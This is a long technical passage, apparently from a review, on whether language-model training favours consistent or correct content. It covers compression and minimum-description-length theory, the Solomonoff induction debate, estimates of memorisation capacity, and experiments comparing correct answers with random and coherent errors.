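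Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, explain the difference with a property called monotonicity. A compressor is monotone if it preserves alphabetical order, so that when one text comes before another, its code does too. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out its intervals in alphabetical order. Let H be the entropy of the source of the texts, which is the shortest average code length that any compressor could achieve. Mazor and colleagues proved two statements about predictors and compressors that run in a feasible time:

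- From a model with an average loss of H + δ bits per text, one can build a monotone compressor with an average code length of at most H + δ + 2.
- From a monotone compressor with an average code length of H + δ, one can build a model with an average loss of at most H + δ.

Feeding random bits into a compressor's decompressor turns the compressor into a model. A text whose code has l bits then comes out with a probability of at least 2^−l, so its loss under this distribution is at most l bits. Because the code preserves order, all texts with the same opening come from one unbroken range of random strings. Binary searches find the two ends of the range, and its width gives the probability of the opening. The probability of a next token is the width for the opening plus that token, divided by the width for the opening alone.

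Without monotonicity, the equivalence can fail badly. Suppose that every text consists of a million pseudorandom bits followed by the 256-bit seed that produced them. A compressor can send just the seed, and the receiver can regenerate the rest. A language model reads from left to right, so it has to predict the million bits before it sees the seed. If the generator is secure, the model can hardly do better than guessing. Most of cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Mazor and colleagues proved that if such functions exist, some sources have a perfect compressor even though every feasible language model's loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

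A short description is therefore not enough to make a text easy to predict, even when a fast program can find that description. The theorem also counts only the bits for the text, so δ does not depend on the length of the compressor's program or the number of weights in the model.

### The cost of errors in bits

Krestnikov's corpora of correct and wrong answers show how large the saving from consistency can be. In the main corpus with random errors, each problem has an average of 12 possible wrong answers. A simplified version has 1,000 problems, each with exactly 12 equally likely wrong answers. Each problem has two documents, one correct and one wrong.

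In Krestnikov's account, a description of such a corpus must state the rules for the correct answers and the system behind the wrong ones, label each document as following one or the other, and supply whatever these leave undetermined. Suppose that the correct rules take 200 bits, as do the single false rule behind the coherent errors and a recipe that lists the 12 possible random errors for any problem. The labels take one bit per document if the code treats the documents separately.

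| Part of the description | Coherent errors (bits) | Random errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for correct answers | 200 | 200 |
| False rule, or recipe for possible errors | 200 | 200 |
| Labels for 2,000 documents | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Choice of each wrong answer | 0 | 3,585 |
| Total | 2,400 | 5,985 |

Once the code has stated the false rule, it needs no more bits for the coherent errors, because each one follows from the rule and the problem. Each random error takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits to pick out from the 12 possibilities, so 1,000 of them take about 3,600 bits. With 10,000 problems, the random errors would take about 36,000 bits, while the false rule would still take 200.

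### Why a shorter code is not yet a preference

The difference of 3,600 bits shows that coherent errors are cheaper to store than random ones. For this to create a preference for the correct answers over random errors, the cost would have to change the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Let q be that probability. With random errors, a model that does not know which error occurs can do no better than divide the remaining 1 − q equally among the 12 possibilities. Its total loss on the two documents about a problem is

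−log₂ q − log₂((1 − q)/12) = −log₂ q − log₂(1 − q) + log₂ 12

The cost of the random error, log₂ 12, is a separate term that does not contain q. The total is therefore lowest at q = 1/2, exactly as it is with coherent errors, where the last term is missing. An ideal predictor that has learned both systems reproduces their proportions, however many bits each one takes. (With random errors, each single wrong answer gets a probability of only 1/24, so comparing the correct answer with one of them gives a false impression of a strong preference.)

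*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that ordinary training lacks MDL's penalty on the length of the model's description. Ordinary training therefore does not penalise a model for memorising every random error in the corpus. Under MDL, memorising the errors would not shorten the total description, because storing an error takes at least as many bits as it saves. But adding the penalty would not change q, since half of the documents would still be correct.

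In one sense, complexity adds to the total loss of a training run. The losses during a first pass through the data sum to a prequential code length, which Yang and colleagues link to the description length of the weights. However, each step of gradient descent is calculated to reduce the loss on the current batch, not the total for the run.

When a model learns within a single context, training can minimise the prequential code length directly. In the 2024 paper *In-context learning and Occam's razor*, a model receives a series of examples and predicts each one from those before it. The sum of its losses over the series is a prequential code length, so minimising it rewards the model for picking up a pattern after only a few examples. The models inferred simpler solutions from their context than networks fitted directly to the same examples, which overfitted. Their solutions could also be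 too simple, and the models sometimes failed on new kinds of task.

### What could tip the balance

A model with little capacity would benefit most from storing the rules. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the 13 possible answers to each problem, so its loss is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits per document. Learning the correct rules lowers the total loss on the 2,000 documents from about 7,400 to 5,600 bits, which saves about nine bits for each of the 200 bits needed to store the rules. Memorising a random error saves at most one bit for each bit stored. A model without room for both should therefore learn the rules and leave out the individual errors. A coherent false rule would also be worth storing.

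This is a preference in what the model stores. A model that has learned the rules but not the individual errors still gets the lowest loss at q = 1/2, but at q = 0.6 its loss on the two documents about a problem is only 0.06 bits higher. Even a small bias in the learner, or a small saving elsewhere, could therefore lead the model to favour the correct answers.

Stopping training early could have a similar effect. Every correct document strengthens rules that also apply to other problems, while a document with a random error mainly raises the probability of that one answer. The model may therefore come to favour correct answers before it has learned how common errors are.

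The training loss does not determine how a model answers problems it has not seen. For a problem in the corpus, a model that has memorised everything can split its probability equally between the correct answer and the wrong answer it has stored. For a new problem, the rules still produce a correct answer, but there is no stored error to receive the other half. Depending on its inductive bias, the model might spread that half over all the possible errors or move some of it to the correct answer. If the errors follow a coherent false rule, that rule also produces an answer to the new problem, and the model can give the other half to that answer.

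These effects are possible, but none follows from the equality between loss and code length. Krestnikov began his experiments from the compression argument, which he now describes as "motivation, not a measured mechanism".

### The dispute over Solomonoff induction

Some researchers make the stronger claim that training does favour short programs. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training approximates Solomonoff's weighting of programs by their length. For any text, they construct a program from a trained model, a compressed version of the text and a random seed. The program decompresses the text and then samples a continuation. A lower loss shortens the compressed text and therefore the program, which gives the program more weight.

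This calculation leaves out the model's weights. Wan and Mei point out that the weights are fixed after training, and treat them as part of the universal computer on which the program runs. The invariance theorem permits this, but the constant it allows can then be as large as the model, which for Chinchilla at two bytes per weight is about 1.1 trillion bits. The proof therefore supports the claim that training shortens the code for the text, but it doesn't show that training favours models with short descriptions.

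Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, object that the training loss has no term for program length. If P is the distribution of the training text and Q the model's distribution, the expected loss is

H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the entropy of the text and D(P‖Q) is the number of extra bits needed because Q differs from P. Training can reduce only the second term, which reaches zero when Q equals P. If someone filters the text or repeats part of it, P changes and the best Q changes with it. The result q = 1/2 is a special case of this.

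Zenil and colleagues do not rule out that a network could learn something like Solomonoff induction, but they deny that the training objective guarantees it. They regard Wan and Mei's construction as compatible with this position because it adds a universal computer and a set of programs that are not part of the loss. The construction also covers only some of the programs that could produce a text, so their weight gives a lower limit on Solomonoff's probability. Increasing that weight raises the limit but does not show that it is close to the probability itself. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version by Wan and Mei explicitly assumes that it is close.

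Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, using a set of 177,591 short programs that generate sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. A mixture that weights these programs by length can also include other predictors. If a predictor has a share w of the total weight, the mixture's code for any sequence is at most log₂(1/w) bits longer than that predictor's code. They used a simple predictor based on how often each digit has appeared so far. With a share of 0.10, the limit is 3.32 bits. On each language model's worst sequence of 24 digits, the model's code was longer than the simple predictor's by 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 bits for the median and 128 bits for the worst.

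However, the limit depends on the chosen share. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, as a mixture could if it gave the simple predictor a share between about 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,000. Other models kept falling behind. The test is evidence against one kind of Solomonoff-like mixture in most of these models, but it measured how they predict digits in a prompt, not what they learn from training text.

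In another of their experiments, the method that compressed better was no better at finding the rule. They gave several methods the first 16 bits of each of 48 binary sequences, all generated by simple rules, and had them predict the next 64. A statistical compressor had a much lower loss on the next bit than a small transformer (0.81 against 6.89), but both got only about 54% of the continuation right. Methods that searched through a list of possible rules got 64% to 75% right.

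Even a perfect Solomonoff predictor would not lastingly favour the correct answers in a corpus like Krestnikov's. Wan and Mei rely on a theorem about texts drawn from any computable source μ. Added up over the whole text, the expected squared error of Solomonoff's predictions is at most

½ ln 2 · K(μ) + constant

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. The total is finite, so the predictions converge to those of the source. If the source gives wrong answers half of the time, the predictor learns to expect wrong answers half of the time. Its preference for short programs affects how quickly it learns this, and therefore matters most when there is little data.

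### Adding a charge for the weights

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, studied training that does penalise the description length of a transformer's weights. The penalty depends on how that length is measured, and a poor measure would overlook some regularities. They proved that suitable measures exist. With these, as the transformer's size limits grow, the shortest total code for the weights and data comes within a constant of the best possible two-part code, whatever the dataset.

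The proof uses part of the transformer as an interpreter. Extra tokens in front of the input hold a program, and a fixed set of weights runs it. The description is then only slightly longer than the program, even if the network is very large. For use with gradient descent, Shaw and colleagues designed a penalty that is low when the weights cluster tightly around a few shared values.

They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They trained some transformers from random weights and constructed another by hand that solves the task with a simple program. All the transformers got every training example right, but their accuracy differed greatly on strings longer than those in the training data.

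| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Loss only | Not counted | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Loss plus charge for weights | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Constructed by hand | Loss plus charge for weights | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the handmade solution, whose total code is more than 3,000 times shorter. Gradient descent starting from random weights did not find it. In a smaller network with the same difficulty, Shaw and colleagues saw the clusters of weight values merge into one, so the weights took many bits to describe.

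Parity may be an especially hard case. A very short program can compute it, but changing any digit changes the answer, whereas random networks tend to compute functions whose answers seldom change when the input changes slightly. The experiment still shows that gradient descent can miss the shortest description even when the objective explicitly rewards short ones, so there is little reason to assume that ordinary training finds it without that reward.

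### Predicting which feature a network will use

The best evidence that networks sometimes behave like MDL learners comes from Marty and colleagues. They modified Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, to give each picture three clues about whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some added noise. Its colour was simpler but less reliable. The last column of pixels held the third clue, a watermark taken from a bank of random patterns. A network could predict the label very well from the watermarks, but only if it had memorised the patterns.

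In a two-part code, a complex feature starts to pay for itself when the number of training examples reaches

N = (extra bits to describe the complex feature) / (bits saved per example)

To estimate a feature's description length, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only that feature predicted the label. They added up how much the loss on new examples exceeded the final loss, as in the regret of a prequential code. They used the loss on the original test data as the code length per example. From these two figures, they calculated where an ideal compressor would switch features.

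They then trained ordinary networks on training sets of different sizes, with all the clues present. To find out which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time in the test pictures and measured the drop in accuracy. When colour competed with shape, the networks used colour with little data and shape with more. When shape competed with watermarks, the networks used shape until there was enough data to make memorising the watermarks worthwhile. More data could therefore make a network worse on pictures from a new source, where the watermarks no longer matched the labels.

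The switching points also moved as the theory predicts. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was a less reliable clue, and they took longer to rely on the watermarks when the bank contained more patterns. Across all versions of the task, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

This is a strong result, partly because Marty and colleagues measured each feature's complexity separately, before the features competed. But the measure reflects how quickly a network learns the feature, so "simple" here means easy for that kind of network to learn. The experiment does not show that networks favour short descriptions more generally. The theory also considers only solutions that use a single feature, so it predicts sudden switches, while the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while. Nobody has yet run the same test on a language model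 with conflicting statements.

For the simplified corpus, the formula predicts when a model should start to use the false rule. The rule takes 200 bits to describe and saves 3.6 bits on each wrong answer compared with spreading the probability over 12 possibilities, so it saves more bits than its description takes after about 56 problems. Storing a random error takes about 13.6 bits, 10 to identify the problem among 1,000 and 3.6 to identify the error. This saves only 3.6 bits if the error occurs once, but about 14.3 bits if it occurs in four documents. Repetition alone can therefore make an arbitrary statement worth memorising, as with the watermarks.

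## The view that frequency and capacity decide what is absorbed

Repetition in the training data may explain much of language models' apparent preference for consistent content. Documents that get a fact right tend to agree, so the same statement recurs across many of them, while mistakes often differ from one document to the next. On this view, a model absorbs whatever occurs often enough, up to the limit of what its weights can hold, and consistency matters only because consistent statements are repeated more often.

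### How disagreement divides the count

Suppose 100 documents give a person's birthplace. Fifty correctly give Lisbon, and the other 50 each give a different wrong town. A model that only matches frequencies assigns Lisbon a probability of 0.5 and each wrong town 0.01, so Lisbon is its most likely answer, 50 times as likely as any of the others. If the wrong documents had all given Porto, Lisbon and Porto would have been equally likely. The total probability of a wrong answer is 0.5 in both cases, so the model has no preference for agreement, although its most likely answer can make it seem to have one.

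Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied the simplest case, with one document on each side. They continued the pretraining of four language models on biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that differed in a single detail, such as the university. When GPT-2 XL was prompted for that detail, its predictions became less certain in the last few layers, as probability moved onto competing answers. The predictions of a version trained on only one biography per person became steadily more certain. The other three models showed the same pattern. This fits frequency matching, but it does not show how evenly the models divided the probability.

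Frequency also matters in ordinary pretraining. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy on a factual question rises with the number of related documents in the training text, and that removing those documents lowers it. Frequent facts are also harder to override. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work which found that, when a prompt gives a false capital for a country, models are more likely to answer with the real one if the country appears often in their training text.

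The relation between frequency and learning is not strict, however. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that a model forgot some facts that had occurred more than 1,000 times (5.2%) and learned some that had occurred ten times or fewer (8%).

### A compressor with limited room

The frequency view does not have to reject the idea that training is compression. Pan and colleagues derive it from that idea by limiting the first part of a two-part code. Their starting point is the Kolmogorov structure function:

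h(C) = min over M of { −log₂ P_M(X) : K(P_M) ≤ C }

Here X is the training text, P_M(X) is the probability that model M gives it, and C is the maximum number of bits allowed for describing the model. The function gives the length of the shortest code for the text that any model of at most C bits can achieve. This length falls as C grows. Once the model contains every regularity in the text, only noise remains, and each further bit added to the model shortens the code by at most one bit.

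Suppose a rule of grammar takes 400 bits to store and saves one bit in each of a million sentences, while each fact takes 40 bits to store and saves 10 bits per mention. A model with limited capacity should then store the rule before any fact mentioned fewer than 10,000 times, because the rule saves more per bit of storage.

| Item | Mentions | Bits saved | Saving per bit stored |
|---|---|---|---|
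| Rule of grammar | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,500 |
| Common fact | 1,000 | 10,000 | 250 |
| Rare fact | 8 | 80 | 2 |

The best use of a model's limited capacity is to store grammar first, then common facts, and rare facts only if there is room left.

To make this precise, Pan and colleagues describe how text might arise. In their Syntax-Knowledge model, each sentence starts with a randomly drawn fact. The fact determines which sentence pattern to use, and the pattern turns it into words. The set of patterns is fixed, but the stock of facts keeps growing. Facts follow a "Chinese restaurant process", in which each new customer (a mention) joins an occupied table (a fact) or starts a new one. With n − 1 customers at K tables, N_k of them at table k, the next customer

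- joins table k with probability (N_k − α) / (n − 1 + β)
- starts a new table with probability (β + αK) / (n − 1 + β)

With α = 0.5, β = 1 and 100 customers at ten tables, the next customer joins a table of 40 with probability 0.39, joins a table of two with probability 0.015, and starts a new table with probability 0.06. Popular tables keep growing, which produces a few very common facts and a long tail of rare ones.

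Pan and colleagues then calculate how many bits an ideal learner wastes per sentence because it has to learn the patterns and facts as it goes. After N sentences, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the waste is at most of the order of

A / N^(1−α) + B / N

where the first term comes from the facts and the second from the syntax. With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in text cuts the syntax term by a factor of 100 but the fact term by only 10. Syntax comes first because every sentence provides evidence about the same few patterns, while a rare fact provides evidence only when it recurs.

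A second result concerns a model that already has access to the true distribution but can store only C bits. If the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^(−1/α), its contribution to the remaining loss is proportional to

min( k^(−1/α), C^(−1/α) )

Facts ranked far beyond C contribute in proportion to their frequency, as if the model had not stored them. For more common facts, the best model uses just enough bits to bring all their contributions down to about the same level. This creates a frequency cut-off, which moves towards rarer facts as the model grows.

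### Facts below the cut-off

Pan and colleagues found such a cut-off when they trained models on invented biographies in which some people were far more common than others. As they increased the size of the models, the loss fell first for the most common people and later for the rarer ones. However many passes it made through the data, a model with 7.2 million weights always failed on facts that occurred fewer than 508 times. Extra passes do not help because they repeat rare and common facts in the same proportion, and the common facts already fill the model's capacity.

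Models trained on educational web pages showed a similar pattern on PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. Small models could not answer questions about rare facts, and the frequency cut-off was lower for larger models. The popularity of a fact's object was used to estimate how often the fact appeared, so this check is rougher than the one with biographies.

When every person appeared equally often in the biographies, the loss stayed nearly flat as model size increased, then dropped sharply at a critical size. Storing any one fact before the others had no advantage. The theory does not cover this case, because the restaurant process cannot produce equal frequencies.

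Pan and colleagues compare the order of learning they describe to simplicity bias, but their theory cannot separate the effects of frequency and simplicity, because grammar in their model is both common and compact. The facts are also independent, so one fact never helps to predict another, and there is no consistency between facts for a model to favour. The results are good evidence that frequency decides which unrelated facts a small model stores, but they are not evidence about facts that support each other.

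### How many bits a model can hold

Neural networks can store a lot of material that has no pattern. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors showed that deep networks could fit completely random labels, which is possible only by memorising them. Measuring how much a language model has memorised is harder, because a correct prediction may come from a general skill. A model that completes "2^100 =" with the right digits may have seen them before or may have calculated them.

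Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the kind of data in question. They call the information that a trained model holds about its particular training set unintended memorisation, and the information about the process behind the data generalisation. Their estimate of unintended memorisation for a text x is

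log₂ [ max( p_model(x), p_ref(x) ) / p_ref(x) ]

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits. If both predict the passage equally well, the trained model has memorised none of it.

To find the maximum a model can memorise, the researchers trained small GPT-style models on random data, which left no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. The researchers calculated the number of bits memorised by subtracting the dataset's code length under the model from the dataset's true information content. This number rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences.

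Models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold

3.6 × 1,000,000,000 / 8 = 450 million bytes

or about 450 megabytes. Stored at two bytes each, the parameters themselves take up 2 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose 15 trillion training tokens fill about 7 terabytes. Its capacity would be 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that, or 0.002 bits per token. Such a model has to leave out nearly all the detail in its training text, and a view on which capacity matters has to explain what it keeps.

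Once a model trained on random sequences reaches its capacity, it can only leave the excess unlearned, whereas a model trained on real text can also learn general patterns. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text, the models memorised individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity, after which unintended memorisation fell. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached that capacity and fell once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. One explanation they offer is that a model without room for each passage has to share information between passages, which leads to generalisation. With the largest datasets, the models could complete training passages about as often as unseen ones, so even the completions of training passages came from general patterns.

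This is where the capacity view comes closest to the compression view, which also predicts that a shortage of room favours patterns.

### Why a later estimate is lower

Song and Ye used the same approach in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) and found a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter. For a billion parameters, that would be about 98 megabytes instead of 450. The two experiments differ in several ways.

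| | Morris and colleagues | Song and Ye |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 100,000 to 20 million | About 5,600 to 20,700 |
| Random information to learn per example | 64 tokens (704 bits) | One label after four random tokens (6.8 bits) |
| Length of training | 1 million steps | At most 5,000 passes, with early stopping |

Song and Ye also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. Both make it harder to memorise arbitrary details. Their models also had to tell the random inputs apart, but only the labels counted towards the total, while almost every token counted in the other experiment. These differences probably explain the gap, but nobody has changed them one at a time to measure each one's effect. Both figures show how much particular models stored after particular training, so they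 are lower limits on what the architecture could hold.

How much a model stores depends partly on how long it is trained. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, recount a result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, whose models stored 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit when trained on it 100 times. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training settings for each model. The width a transformer needed to memorise N random facts then grew only with the logarithm of N, up to about 50,000 facts. Storing more facts still took considerably more parameters, because the vocabulary grew with the number of facts, and so did the table of weights that represents it. But the result suggests that no fixed number of bits per parameter applies to every model.

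Capacity also affects the speed of learning long before a model is full. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to memorise random labels was roughly

12 · exp(11.1 f)

where f is the share of the model's estimated capacity that the labels take up. A dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and one that fills half of it takes about 3,100. A model trained for only a few passes may therefore fail to memorise a rare statement even when it has room for it.

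### Learning how to recall

In the simplest version of the frequency view, how well a model learns a fact depends only on how often that fact appears in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that models learn facts less independently than this. They trained a transformer with 44 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, on biographies of invented people with six attributes each. They then tested it on each person's attributes in wordings it had not seen used for that person.

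Learning had three phases. The model first learned the overall statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal model would reach without information about any individual. After the plateau, the model began to connect people with their own attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns that link a name to the place where an attribute is needed. To test this, the researchers trained a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

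Making some people more common in the training data shortened the plateau but slowed later learning about rare people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave better results than any fixed mixture tested. Frequent facts can therefore help a model learn rare ones, because both use the same recall mechanism. Counting how often a fact appears does not capture this benefit.

How a fact is repeated also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence did much worse on questions that required them to apply the fact or combine it with others. Documents that agree usually express a fact in different words, so their advantage may come partly from this variety.

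The order in which models learn skills is even harder to explain by frequency. Liu and colleagues, who call this order an implicit curriculum, found that it was similar in two models from the same project (a rank correlation of 0.87), although one model's training data was weighted towards code and the other's towards ordinary language. They also predicted how a combined skill would develop without testing it during training. They recorded the model's internal activity when it answered each task correctly, then based their predictions on the learning curves of tasks with similar activity. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model.

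Few documents contain a request to translate a word and then put it in capitals, so this skill probably depends more on its component skills than on its own frequency. But those component skills may still develop in order of frequency. Liu and colleagues did not count how often each skill occurs in the training text, and different collections of text can have many of the same frequent patterns.

### Equal frequency, unequal consistency

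Patterns also let a model take in more than its capacity for unrelated facts would allow. In Song and Ye's main experiment, small transformers learned modular division, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, from half of the possible problems. For several versions of the task, the smallest models to get nearly everything right had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to memorise the training answers, according to the capacity estimate. They were also right on the unseen half of the problems. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers could store more facts when some followed from others, as when a relation holds in both directions.

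These results favour the compression view over the view that only the number of statements matters, but they come from comparisons between separate datasets. When statements conflict within one dataset, the two views often lead to the same prediction.

| Training text | Prediction from frequency alone | Prediction from a preference for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Common truth, rare scattered errors | Truth favoured | Truth favoured |
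| Truth and one coherent error, equally common | Neither favoured | Neither favoured |
| Truth and scattered errors, equally common in total | Neither favoured | Truth favoured |

The views' predictions differ only in the last row. (If a coherent error is more common than the truth, frequency should favour the error, as Krestnikov observed.) A fair test must add up the probabilities of all possible wrong answers, because comparing the truth with only one of them brings back Lisbon's 50-to-1 advantage.

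Limited capacity is unlikely to affect this test in Krestnikov's main corpus. Calculated as for the simplified corpus, its 5,000 random errors take about 16 bits each to store, or about 80,000 bits in total. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, about 100,000 parameters would be enough, and the smallest model has 3.5 million. If the models still favour the correct answers, it is more likely because training ended before they had memorised the errors, or because the rules affect their predictions in some other way.

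A defender of the frequency view could reply that we should count patterns rather than whole answers. Every correct answer to a problem about expanding brackets uses the same rule, while a particular random error may occur only once, so the correct pattern is more frequent even when the numbers of correct and wrong documents are equal. But this version of the view makes the same predictions as a preference for consistency, because a set of statements is consistent when the same pattern recurs in them. Experiments with equal numbers of correct and wrong documents can therefore test only the narrower claim that models copy the proportions of whole answers.

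## Tests with correct and incorrect answers at equal frequency

If a model only copies the proportions of answers in its training text, it should give equal probability to correct answers and random errors when the two are equally common in total. Krestnikov tested this in more than 500 training runs. Early versions of the paper reported that models favoured correct answers over random errors in up to 85% of comparisons. The revised version uses a different measure, reports a much smaller preference and drops several of the original conclusions.

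### The corpora and the models

The problems cover multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and each solution is a short derivation in English. A random error changes one randomly chosen step. A coherent false rule changes about three steps on average, because it affects every step where it applies.

The main corpus pairs a correct solution to each problem with a wrong one. In a second corpus, each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. Krestnikov used new problems to test models trained on the second corpus. For models trained on the main corpus, he used the training problems themselves, because the proportion of correct answers is known to be exactly one half for each.

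Most experiments used models with the GPT-2 architecture and 3.5 million, 12 million, 26 million or 86 million parameters, usually with four runs per condition. The models read text one character at a time and were trained from scratch for 5,000 steps. Later experiments used models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, mostly with the newer Qwen3 architecture.

### Why comparing two answers misleads

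The original measure was pair accuracy. The model receives each problem twice, followed once by the correct solution and once by a wrong one, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the correct solution the higher probability. A model with no preference can be expected to score 50% only when each problem has a single possible wrong answer.

Random errors split the probability of a wrong answer among different wrong answers, as the scattered wrong towns did in the Lisbon example. Krestnikov calls this mass splitting. The table shows the results of frequency matching alone when the possible errors are equally likely. The last row uses the main corpus's average of 12 random errors per problem.

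| Possible wrong answers | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of each wrong answer | Pairs won by the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | About half, decided by small inaccuracies |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | All |
| 12 | 1/2 | 1/24 | All |

A score of 85% against random errors is therefore no evidence of a preference. It is lower than a perfect frequency matcher's score, probably because small models estimate the probabilities imprecisely.

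The revised paper replaces pair accuracy with the aggregate share, which is the probability of the correct answer divided by the summed probability of the correct answer and every false answer the error generator could produce:

aggregate share = p(correct) / [ p(correct) + Σ p(false answer i) ]

Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and each of 12 errors 0.02, with the remaining 0.46 going to strings that the corpus could never contain. The correct answer is 15 times as likely as any single error, but its aggregate share, meaning its fraction of the combined probability of the correct answer and all 12 errors, is only 0.30/0.54, or about 56%. Frequency matching gives 50% however many errors are possible, so 50% is the null value, expected if the model has no preference. The calculation needs a complete list of the possible errors for each problem, which a program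 can produce for this artificial corpus but not for ordinary text.

The aggregate share is biased because a model that has not learned to solve the problems gives some probability to wrong answers. To measure this bias, Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only, so their share should have been 100%. When scored against 18 possible errors per problem, models with 86 million weights reached 99.7%, but those with 3.5 million reached 64.1%. Because this bias can only lower the share, a value above 50% is hard to dismiss, but one below 50% may simply mean that the model is bad at mathematics.

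### A small preference over random errors

The table compares the two measures. All values are percentages.

| Measure and corpus | 3.5M weights | 12M | 26M | 86M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy, random errors, main corpus | 71.7 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 87.4 |
| Aggregate share, random errors, main corpus | 18.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| Aggregate share, random errors, second corpus | 50.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
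| Aggregate share, coherent errors, second corpus | 47.3 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

On the main corpus, only the largest of these models favoured the correct answers. It gave them 59.0% of the relevant probability, 9 points above the null value of 50%. Its pair accuracy was 37 points above 50%, so that original measure exaggerated the effect about fourfold. The smaller models gave most of the relevant probability to wrong answers, even though their pair accuracy was above 50%. Inability to solve the problems could have hidden a preference for correct answers in these models, so their low shares do not rule one out. On the second corpus, where the task seems to be easier, the preference appeared in models with only 12 million weights. Shares this close to 50% barely raise the training loss, so training does little to move them back to 50%.

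Further runs with 86-million-weight models used different numbers of random errors per problem. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct answer 20% of the time.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Frequency matching (%) | Aggregate share (%) | Share where answers have equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
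| 2 | 33.3 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 36.1 | 31.4 |

The correct answer's lead over its frequency did not shrink as the errors multiplied. Wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one in the corpus, but by less than two to one in the model's probabilities. This is good evidence against the simplest frequency view, in which a model copies the proportions of whole answers, although it comes from only two runs per condition. (The first row is below 59.0% because these runs were scored on a slightly different set of problems.)

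A model could produce the same pattern by matching the frequency of steps instead of whole answers. A document with a random error still has correct steps, so correct steps outnumber wrong ones even when half of the documents are wrong. Take derivations with two steps, half of which contain one error. Each step is then wrong in a quarter of the documents. If a model judges each step separately, without checking whether the derivation already contains an error, it gives the fully correct solution a probability of

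3/4 × 3/4 = 0.5625

and gives solutions with exactly one error a total of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.375. The remaining 0.0625 goes to solutions with two errors, which the corpus never contains and the aggregate share does not count. The share is 0.5625/0.9375, or 60%. With two and four wrong solutions per problem, the same calculation gives 50% and 43%, so the excess over the null value grows, as it did in the experiment. This is the version of the frequency view that counts patterns, and the aggregate share alone cannot distinguish it from a preference for consistency. Problems with a single step would be a cleaner test.

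### Coherent errors follow the counts

With a coherent false rule, each problem has only one possible wrong answer, so probability mass is not split among several wrong answers. On the main corpus, the correct answer's aggregate share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Models therefore did not favour the truth over an equally common and consistent falsehood, and if anything slightly favoured the falsehood.

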